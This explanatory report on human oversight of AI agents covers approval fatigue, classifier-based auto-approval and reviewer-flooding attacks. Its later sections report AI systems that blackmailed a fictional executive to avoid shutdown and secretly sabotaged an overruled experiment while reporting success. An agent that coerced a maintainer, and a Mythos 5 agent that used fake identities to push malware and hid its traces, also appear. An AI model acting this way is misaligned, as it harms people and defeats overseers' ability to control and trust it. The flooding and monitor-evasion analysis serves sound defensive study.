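Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97% in August 2026. Anthropic attributes these high rates to approval fatigue and believes many users approve by reflex.

The approval rate alone doesn't measure how carefully users review requests. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user refuses those 10 and 60 others in which the agent has misunderstood the task, and approves 93%. A careless user who refuses 70 requests at random also approves 93%, but on average stops fewer than one of the 10 dangerous ones. The override rates for hospital drug warnings were ambiguous for the same reason. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful or that newer models made fewer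 bad proposals.

Users can also supervise an agent without answering requests. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) mostly gave agents small tasks, which made the results easier to check afterwards. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often.

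According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users do push back on some things, but a plan gives them more to disagree with, including matters of taste, than a request to run a routine test.

In a survey of 16 people for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read approval requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to stop them.

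### Experiments with requests that people should refuse

A better test is to show people dangerous requests and count how many they approve. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

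This is the largest experiment of its kind, and the average is alarmingly low. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a mistake. Anthropic also published the result while announcing a replacement for manual approval, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The decline during sessions is less certain than the average, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, and those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start.

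An attentive user can also approve a dangerous request because nothing in it looks wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file and then ask to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Only the earlier steps reveal that the file contains the invoices the user wanted to withhold.

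Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting requests on 80 volunteers, 20 for each. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
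| The same facts, reorganised around the action's overall effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from reorganising it could be due to chance. Volunteers took about twice as long over the best requests as over the short descriptions. At those speeds, a user who receives 100 requests a day would spend 55 minutes on them instead of 27.

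Yan studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the user. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

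| Who decided | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18 | 60% |
| An AI model first, then the user | 10 | 54% |
| The user's own rules first, then the user | 11 | 40% |

The rules did worst because people set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that reached them. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel protected, but the experiment did not test this.

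Users approved 46% of the seven requests they should have questioned when the AI model filtered requests, compared with 40% without the filter, even though filtering should have made their job easier by cutting the total from 18 requests to ten. The difference is small, and 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone. Some approvals may also not have been mistakes. Among people who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome.

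Anthropic's testers approved a far larger share of bad requests than people in the other two experiments, and they also saw the fewest. That fits the low-prevalence effect. But the experiments also differed in their participants, tasks and kinds of request, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

### What replaced some of the requests

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off.

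Anthropic first reduced the number of requests with a sandbox, an enclosed environment in which an agent can act freely but can't reach other files or the network without permission. In the company's own use, the sandbox cut requests by 84%. It must be configured carefully, and some tasks require access that it blocks.

In March 2026 Anthropic launched auto mode, in which an AI classifier makes most of the approval decisions (described in its *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, and edits within the project folder, which the user can review and undo. The classifier judges the rest, including shell commands and web requests. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something, as it could a human approver.

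The classifier runs a fast check that flags anything suspicious, then a slower check on whatever was flagged. Together, the two checks wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who had asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

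Anthropic acknowledged at the time that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checked every request. Its later experiment suggests that few people do. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. Of the 116 it let through, the testers had refused only six, so adding their refusals would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. People might pay more attention if they saw only the hard cases, but the experiment did not test that.

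Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Another AI model graded the sessions. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain some of the gap.

In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. When the classifier blocks something, the agent usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

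### A model of a tiring reviewer

Any system that still asks people about some actions needs a rule for choosing which ones. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the independent researcher Emre Turan considers how many to escalate. A guard program scores the risk of each action, lets low-scoring ones run, and sends the rest to a person. After l reviews, the chance that the person correctly judges a dangerous action is

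r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. Up to that point the reviewer makes no mistakes. Each further review reduces r by two percentage points, until it reaches a minimum of 20%.

Suppose C is 25 and an attacker hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless filler actions. A cautious guard that escalates 88% of harmless actions sends the reviewer 44 of them first. That is 19 more than the reviewer can handle, so r is 1 − 0.02 × 19, or 62%. The chance of a miss is 38%, close to the 40% in Turan's simulation. A more selective guard that escalates 26% sends 13, which is within the reviewer's limit, so the reviewer catches the malicious action.

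The table applies the formula to floods of different sizes.

| Harmless filler actions | Reviews at 88% escalation | Chance of a miss | Reviews at 26% escalation | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44 | 38% | 13 | 0% |
| 100 | 88 | 80% | 26 | 2% |
| 150 | 132 | 80% | 39 | 28% |
| 250 | 220 | 80% | 65 | 80% |

A large enough flood therefore defeats the selective guard too. The reviewer begins to tire after about 96 filler actions instead of 28, which is an improvement but only a small obstacle to an attacker who can generate filler automatically. The figures also depend on the guard escalating the malicious action, and a guard that escalates less is more likely to let that action run without review.

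Turan examined this trade-off on a set of 125 actions with no attacker. Dangerous actions could get through if the guard didn't escalate them or if the tired reviewer approved them.

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the guard escalated everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
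| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating every action was less safe than escalating at a middle rate at each of the three capacities. When every action is escalated, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 reaches the 20% minimum after 65 reviews and judges the remaining 60 actions at that level. Reviewing harmless actions early in the list uses up attention that the reviewer needs for dangerous ones later.

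This result depends on a fatigue curve that Turan chose and did not fit to measurements of people. All the reviewers were simulated. The modelled reviewer never recovers from fatigue, whereas Mackworth's watchers recovered fully after half an hour's rest.

The 125 actions are also unlike ordinary work. Turan selected mostly difficult cases and personally labelled 83 of them as dangerous, including many that only needed someone's approval. Three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, simulated by language models, agreed only moderately about the same actions. The cautious reviewer rated 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87.

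*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) varied the assumptions about fatigue across 21,840 simulated trials, and the ranking of the policies changed, including which was best. Reducing requests helped only if the remaining ones were those that mattered.

Anthropic's testers differed most from the reviewer in Turan's model at the start of a session, when the modeled reviewer catches everything but the testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands. Fatigue during the session can't explain most of those early misses. If the testers are typical, sending people fewer requests might prevent the later drop to 5%, but to catch far more than 17%, they would have to read requests properly from the beginning. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that more informative requests could help people do that.

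### One reviewer, several agents

Developers increasingly run several agents at once. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers and researchers at their own organisation. Most typically ran three coding sessions at a time, and one described delegating small tasks to 20 sessions in the cloud. Interviewees started extra sessions to avoid waiting for the first, but then missed requests for input and lost track of which session was doing what.

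If each agent makes 20 requests an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to judge, one agent takes up ten minutes of the user's hour, three take up half of it, and six take up all of it. The real load would be heavier because the user also has to remember what each agent is doing. In Turan's model, three agents that each perform 50 harmless actions have the same effect as a flood of 150. Even with the selective guard, the reviewer would then have a 28% chance of missing a dangerous action.

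Long and colleagues built a tool that shows the state of every agent and highlights those waiting for an answer. In a study with 16 developers, people completed 63% more tasks per unit of time with the tool and, on average, supervised one more agent at peak. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. Such a tool could increase the load on users by encouraging them to run more agents than they can properly check.

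Agents can also start subagents and give them part of the task. The main agent's instructions look like the user's to a subagent, so a task the user never requested can appear authorised. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks a task when the main agent delegates it and reviews the subagent's actions before the results return to the main agent. A person supervising these agents may find that no single log contains the reasoning behind a decision.

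In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call the general problem "oversight saturation". They warn that it can set in unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through. An organisation could therefore have a perfect safety record even though the reviewer who approves every action stopped reading the requests months ago.

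### Overload as a recognised threat

Security organisations now treat overloaded reviewers as a weakness that attackers can exploit. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has released guidance on threats to AI agents since February 2025 (OWASP, 2025). The December edition, *Agentic AI* (2025), lists 17 threats. The tenth, "Overwhelming Human in the Loop", covers attackers who use excessive requests, complexity or time pressure to make people approve things hastily. OWASP considers systems with many agents especially vulnerable.

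OWASP gives three scenarios. In one, an attacker floods reviewers with tasks and artificial deadlines until they rush their approvals. In another, the attacker tampers with the screen reviewers use to make decisions and hides important information. In the third, the attacker gradually introduces inconsistencies until reviewers no longer know what to trust. Patton and colleagues similarly feared in 2001 that false alerts could discredit a detector's records. OWASP separately lists attacks that exhaust computing power and attacks that exploit users' trust in an agent.

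All three scenarios are hypothetical. By contrast, OWASP's entry on compromised software components describes a real case in which someone inserted a destructive instruction into Amazon's coding assistant. The entry on overload is good evidence that specialists take the threat seriously, but it doesn't show that anyone has carried out such an attack.

OWASP also published a shorter list of the top ten threats to AI agents in December 2025. The list, as given in Security Boulevard's *OWASP Project Publishes List of Top Ten AI Agent Threats* (2025), includes the exploitation of people's trust in agents but has no separate entry for overloading human reviewers. A company that checks its agents against only this list could easily overlook how many requests its reviewers receive.

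## AI systems that deceive or threaten their reviewers, 2022 to 2026

When a person approves a model's answer during training, the approval changes how the model behaves with everyone, whereas approving an agent's request lets one action through. OpenAI trained InstructGPT and ChatGPT, both released in 2022, by asking people to compare answers. A second program learned to predict which answers people would prefer, and training adjusted the model to score well on those predictions. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the people comparing answers approve a wrong one because it looks right, training makes such answers more common.

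### Training that makes errors persuasive

Suppose a model is right in a share a of its answers, and people approve a share h of the right answers and a share w of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is

a × h + (1 − a) × w

If the model is right half the time, and people approve 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the approval rate is 60%. Training could raise that rate to 72% by making the model right 80% of the time. Training could also raise it to 72% with no gain in accuracy, if people came to approve 64% of the wrong answers. A developer who sees only the approval rate can't tell the two outcomes apart.

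In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They used it to train one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct. People approved more of the outputs after the training, but the models were no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often than before, and faulty programs about 18 points more often. Although nobody had asked either model to mislead anyone, the first had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The second wrote programs that passed the simple checks people tried but failed on other inputs.

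A team that re-examined the code in 2025 argued that bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When it fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, it did not find the effect. The team did not dispute that training on approval can favour misleading answers. The models were also small even for 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the rest properly. If real training worked the same way, typical reviewers doing a spot check would find nothing wrong.

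Later experiments with people have mostly tested models that researchers deliberately made persuasive or deceptive. In a study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 models. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The study measured whether people changed their opinions, but not whether they could spot the false claims.

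Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested a task closer to a reviewer's job in *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (2024). People made a fictional business decision with help from a model that had secret instructions to steer them towards the wrong choice. A model that pushed hard misled more people but also aroused more suspicion. That suspicion is mildly encouraging, although today's models are far more capable. None of these experiments measured how often experts miss errors in the long pieces of work that agents now produce.

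### Attacks through an AI adviser

Many reviewers now ask an AI tool for advice before they decide. An attacker who controls that advice can mislead even an alert, experienced reviewer.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, showed how strongly advice can influence radiologists. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system, but the researchers had chosen its suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

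| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The most experienced group had only five radiologists, and they knew that no patient depended on their answers. Still, the drop was large in every group. Like the researchers, an attacker could give good advice until the reviewer trusts it, then give bad advice on the case that matters.

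A false but coherent explanation can make an AI's wrong verdict more convincing, even though developers often add explanations to help people oversee AI. Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2025) had 589 people judge news headlines with the help of a language model. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, and more than a wrong verdict with no explanation. Explanations with obvious gaps in their logic misled people less.

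In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia found 17 research papers on arXiv, by authors at 14 institutions, that contained hidden instructions for AI tools to review them positively. The instructions were in white or tiny letters, so a reviewer reading the paper would not notice them, but one who gave it to an AI tool, which many journals forbid, might receive flattering advice. One author defended the instructions as a trap for reviewers who break that rule. Nikkei Asia did not establish whether the instructions had changed any decision.

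### Blackmail at a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a series of tests in which models threatened a person who was about to shut them down. Researchers gave each model a goal and control of an email account at a fictional company. The model could read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Instructions against such behavior reduced blackmail but did not end it. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life.

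Critics objected that the setting was artificial. The researchers had deliberately closed off gentler options and put the planned shutdown and the affair in the same small set of emails. Anthropic acknowledged that this may have made blackmail an unusually obvious next step, as it would be in a story. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, most of them at AISI, criticised research on scheming AI more broadly in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared it with the ape language experiments of the 1970s, in which researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes, ran too few controls and described behaviour in human terms.

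When researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it decided the situation was real and in under 7% of those in which it decided it was a test. This is evidence against the explanation that the models were only playing along with an obvious fiction, since they should then have blackmailed most often when they recognised it as one. But the runs were grouped by the model's own conclusion, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one.

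*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. These results are hard to interpret because the tests are famous and newer models may recognise them. Lynch and colleagues therefore searched for new scenarios in which models misbehave.

In one case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a fictional research project and objected to an experiment on ethical grounds. The project lead overruled it and restricted where it could post. Gemini then secretly replaced a file so that the experiment would have no effect, and reported that the run had succeeded. When the lead later asked whether the run had used the approved data and whether the summary had left out any changes, Gemini admitted what it had done.

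Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 hid one unauthorised backup, and the other ten models hid nothing in their 200 runs. Every model sometimes changed or paused the work without permission but told the team.

The researchers adjusted the scenario while testing it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results are not a fair ranking of the models. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. The lead's specific questions exposed the change only because Gemini answered truthfully.

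### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent attacked a real reviewer, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts. Shambaugh had closed a code change from the agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, because the project wanted a person to be responsible for each contribution and had set that task aside for newcomers. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that gives a model broad access to a computer and lets it work unattended.

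The agent researched Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice against AI and suggested that he felt threatened. Lynch and colleagues describe the post as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision. The attempt failed, and the agent later published an apology. Shambaugh could answer the accusations in public, but he worried about what such a post might do to someone with a secret to protect.

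The agent's operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously. The operator described the agent as an experiment that ran with little supervision, and denied asking for the post or reading it before publication. But the operator had told the agent to answer comments on its code without asking first. A file that set the agent's personality contained instructions not to back down when it believed it was right and not to let people intimidate it.

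Nobody has independently confirmed this account, and an operator who ordered the attack would have good reason to deny it. If the account is true, the agent chose to attack Shambaugh personally, but it was following general instructions to be combative. The operator had also given up the chance to stop it.

### The AISI incident of July 2026

The agent that invented identities to pressure a maintainer five months later did so during a hacking challenge run by AISI, which ran it 122 times in all with seven models. AISI staff stopped every run within an hour of noticing the unusual network traffic, then searched the records and found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs.

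Of these 19 actions, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by the agent that pressured the maintainer.

That agent's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after its permitted attempts failed, the agent noticed a machine in the network contacting GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. It looked for a project that the machine might download software from and chose one whose developers had nothing to do with the test. The agent expected that if the project accepted its malicious code, the machine would install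 it.

The agent's false identities gave the maintainer the impression that several people wanted the change. The accounts that complained about xz Utils may have had the same effect. When a maintainer warned others about the agent's activity, the agent replied, "I don't think your warning is fair". AISI found that the agent also considered returning under a new identity.

Besides trying to persuade the maintainer, the agent sent messages and files directly to people. Some were meant to persuade them to run malicious code, and others were aimed at the AI coding tools they used. The agent also hid instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them. The messages aimed at AI systems were attacks on AI advisers, like the hidden text in research papers, but an AI coding tool can also run the code.

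Another agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with agents working on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused its accounts. A reviewer who blocks an account after one attack could therefore face another agent that already has information about the first attempt.

The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. A member of the public who had also become suspicious opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. It helped that code review is fail-closed, meaning that code is not accepted unless a reviewer approves it, and that the maintainer had one suspicious submission to judge rather than a long queue. The refusal shows that an attentive reviewer could stop this agent, but one case is not enough to estimate how often reviewers would do so.

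UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October it had resumed most of its testing, with tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### The October replays

The agent had described the people it targeted as "personas" in the exercise. If it had sincerely believed this, a clear correction should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI by replaying the incident without internet access.

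An agent on a long task can't process its whole history at once, so its software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued from there while another program simulated the outside world's replies. In separate runs, the researchers interrupted the model to ask it about the maintainer.

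With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules of the exercise. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers counted preparation as continuing, so some runs did not reach harmful action. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only three of 25 runs.

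The last result is worrying because a ban should stop every run. It also suggests that an explicit ban affects Mythos 5 much more than evidence that a person would be hurt does. In July, AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering, because it had not thought this necessary with models trained to behave well.

All of the seven models in the main comparison except Anthropic's Opus 5.5 often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they answered that it would cause real harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but slight or absent in the others.

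The researchers also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was not real. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding tool, though many human developers keep such files. In about a third, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of it, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model favours whichever conclusion lets it finish the task.

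To see whether the behaviour was specific to one incident, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 other simulated hacking challenges and tested eight models.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
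| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Against the rules or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column makes GPT-5.5's perfect score less reassuring, since the model might have gone further if that had been easier. Opus 4.8's figure may also be too low, because it ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs. It still tried to influence a human reviewer in 11 of them.

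Newer Anthropic models did much better, but they also suspected far more often that they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. The improvement could therefore reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have attacked more readily than it would have attacked real people, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results it received were fabricated.

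### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic analysed the July records separately and, according to Constantin, called the episode "a serious failure of alignment". It also found that newer models began the same attack far less often in replays.

Anthropic had already published a study of four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. In July, Anthropic said the models attacked because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now said the models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and pursued the task recklessly.

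In that study, Mythos 5 was more likely to admit that its actions might cause harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic also tested automatic monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning misled them into believing that the environment was simulated. Monitors that could block actions as they happened caught it reliably. A person who reads such reasoning to check an agent could make the same mistake.

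### Test conditions, task pressure or misalignment

AISI's test conditions allowed an agent to reach the maintainer. If internet access had been off, or the usual misuse filters had been on, the attack might have been impossible. But the conditions don't explain why the agent chose deception. It could have used the internet only to download tools, as AISI had intended, and Mythos 5 took no unsanctioned action in 34 of its 43 runs.

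AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route, leaving the agent almost no legitimate way to succeed. But AISI adds that some agents broke rules even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI could measure the effect of pressure by randomly including the mistake in some runs of the same challenge and comparing how often agents target outsiders with and without it.

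Neither explanation accounts for the replays, in which Mythos 5 kept attacking even when it could say that a real person would be hurt. This is the best evidence of misalignment, a failure to act as developers intend and within the limits they set. It is more credible because both organisations acknowledged their share of the responsibility, although AISI could have used misalignment to excuse its test design and Anthropic could have used the faulty instructions to excuse its model.

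The cause of the misalignment is much less certain. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them complete a task, but had little information about the training. Anthropic, which had that information, could not identify a single root cause. It found examples of biased reasoning in training records, but these did not become more common as training went on, which is evidence against the simplest version of the theory.

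### Disabling oversight or getting past a reviewer

The models that blackmailed the fictional executive were trying to disable oversight, since the executive was about to shut them down. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also trying to disable oversight when it hid its sabotage from the project lead, who had already overruled it. Both cases come from simulations that researchers designed to provoke misconduct.

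In the two cases with real victims, the agents treated a reviewer as an obstacle. Shambaugh and the maintainer in July could refuse the agents' code but had no other power over them. If they had accepted the code, the agents would have had no further reason to bother them. AISI's staff could have stopped the July agent, but it did not target them. AISI found no attempt to attack its own systems or break out of the isolated environment where the agents ran.

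It is harder to classify the agent's editing of its earlier activity. The edits hid evidence from people who were checking its conduct, which is an attack on oversight in a narrow sense. But the agent made them after a public challenge to its submission, most likely to get the code accepted. The models in the RLHF experiments need not have had any purpose, since training on people's approval may have been enough to make the models' errors harder to catch.

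## How to protect the capacity to oversee

A defence of human oversight has to keep working after attackers learn about it. Number matching stops people from approving logins by reflex, but an attacker who is already chatting with the victim can tell them which number to enter. Researchers have rarely tested other defences against an attacker who adapts. Most trials of breaks, second reviewers and AI assistance had no attacker, so they show how these defences perform under normal conditions.

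### The German threat model

Ditz and colleagues applied threat modelling, a standard security exercise, to oversight. They first drew a map of an imaginary oversight system, with the overseers at its centre. The AI system sends the overseers data on how it is running, and they send back corrections or a command to stop. The overseers also receive reports from users, instructions from managers, and guidelines from an outside advisory board. They have their own software to help interpret what the AI system is doing.

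The team then listed what needs protection, including the overseers' login details, users' personal data, and the confidentiality, correctness and availability of the whole system. The list also includes Sterz and colleagues' four requirements for effective oversight.

The team looked for possible attacks with STRIDE, a checklist named after the initials of six classes of threat. The table gives an example of each class, mostly from the team's imaginary eye clinic, where an AI system reads retinal scans and doctors check its diagnoses.

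| Threat class | Example | Main countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (using a false identity) | A fake email from the clinic's IT support tricks a doctor into revealing a password | Training, encryption, intrusion detection |
| Tampering | A patient wears contact lenses that make the AI misread the scan | Transparency about the system's components, simulated attacks |
| Repudiation (breaking rules without leaving a reliable record) | Someone bribes or threatens an overseer, who then alters the logs | Training, transparency, simulated attacks |
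| Information disclosure | A visitor left alone in a consulting room copies patient data | Encryption |
| Denial of service | Ransomware disables the computers doctors use to check results | Network management, intrusion detection |
| Elevation of privilege (gaining extra rights) | The AI system gains the power to overrule its overseers | Simulated attacks, transparency |

The model covers bribery and coercion well but largely omits exhaustion. Ditz and colleagues mention that fatigue can impair overseers, but their denial-of-service class covers only attacks on networks and software, and their remedy is to filter out malicious traffic. Three hundred decoy alerts would overwhelm the analyst in the earlier example, but they are far too little traffic to strain a network. Intrusion detection, another of their countermeasures, would produce more alerts for someone to read.

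Ditz and colleagues describe their list as a starting point, and an organisation could extend it easily. The map already shows users sending reports directly to overseers. A security team could work out how many reports an attacker could send that way, how many the overseers can judge in a day, and what happens to the rest.

### When the queue is full

Suppose a team can review 100 items a day and normally receives 80. An attacker adds 100 harmless items a day for five days. In a fail-open system, 80 of the 180 daily items pass unread, so a malicious item has a 44% chance of getting through without review.

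A fail-closed system lets nothing through unread, but the backlog grows by 80 items a day and reaches 400 after five days of flooding. An item that arrives at the end of the flood waits four days. The team can then reduce the backlog by only 20 items a day, so it needs another 20 days to clear it. The attack disrupts the work for 25 days in total, which may be all the attacker wanted.

Whether to hold items depends on how much harm a delay would do, which is little for a stranger's code change but can be a lot for a report of a real vulnerability. The scanner in the imaginary eye clinic is in effect fail-open, because it keeps working when the clinic's network is down. This allows emergency examinations, but Ditz and colleagues accept that effective oversight of them would be impossible. The clinic could at least mark those scans for review once the network is back.

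An attacker can also exploit a rule that carelessly weighs the harm of letting items through against the harm of delaying them. Suppose letting a harmful item through is 1,000 times as bad as delaying a genuine one. The team should then hold any item with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If 0.2% of items are normally harmful, it should hold everything it can't read. But if the attacker adds enough harmless decoys to lower that share to 0.09%, a rule based on the average item would release the whole queue, including the malicious item. That rule wrongly treats delaying a decoy as being as bad as delaying a genuine item. Counting only delays to genuine items lowers the threshold to about 0.04%, so the team should still hold the queue.

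People who are tired of waiting may also switch a fail-closed system off, as some Claude Code users do with permission checks.

#### Reserved capacity and limits per sender

A team can reserve some of its review time for established senders. Suppose they account for 60 of the 80 genuine items a day, and the team reserves 60 of its 100 daily reviews for them. During the flood, it still reads everything they send. The other 40 reviews are split among 20 genuine items from newcomers and 100 from the attacker, so each of these items has a one in three chance of being read.

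In a fail-open system, reserving review capacity for established senders would help an attacker with a new account by raising a malicious item's chance of passing unread from 44% to 67%. Reserved capacity therefore needs a fail-closed rule for newcomers. Reserved capacity also gives attackers a reason to become established senders, as Jia Tan did at xz Utils, or to steal an established sender's account.

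Limits per sender have a similar weakness. If each account may send two items a day, an attacker needs 50 accounts to send 100 items in a day, which is an obstacle only if accounts are expensive or hard to create. Tedesco and Aickelin proposed throttling alerts by type, which doesn't require identifying senders but can hide a real alert that resembles the decoys.

#### Sandboxes and reversible actions

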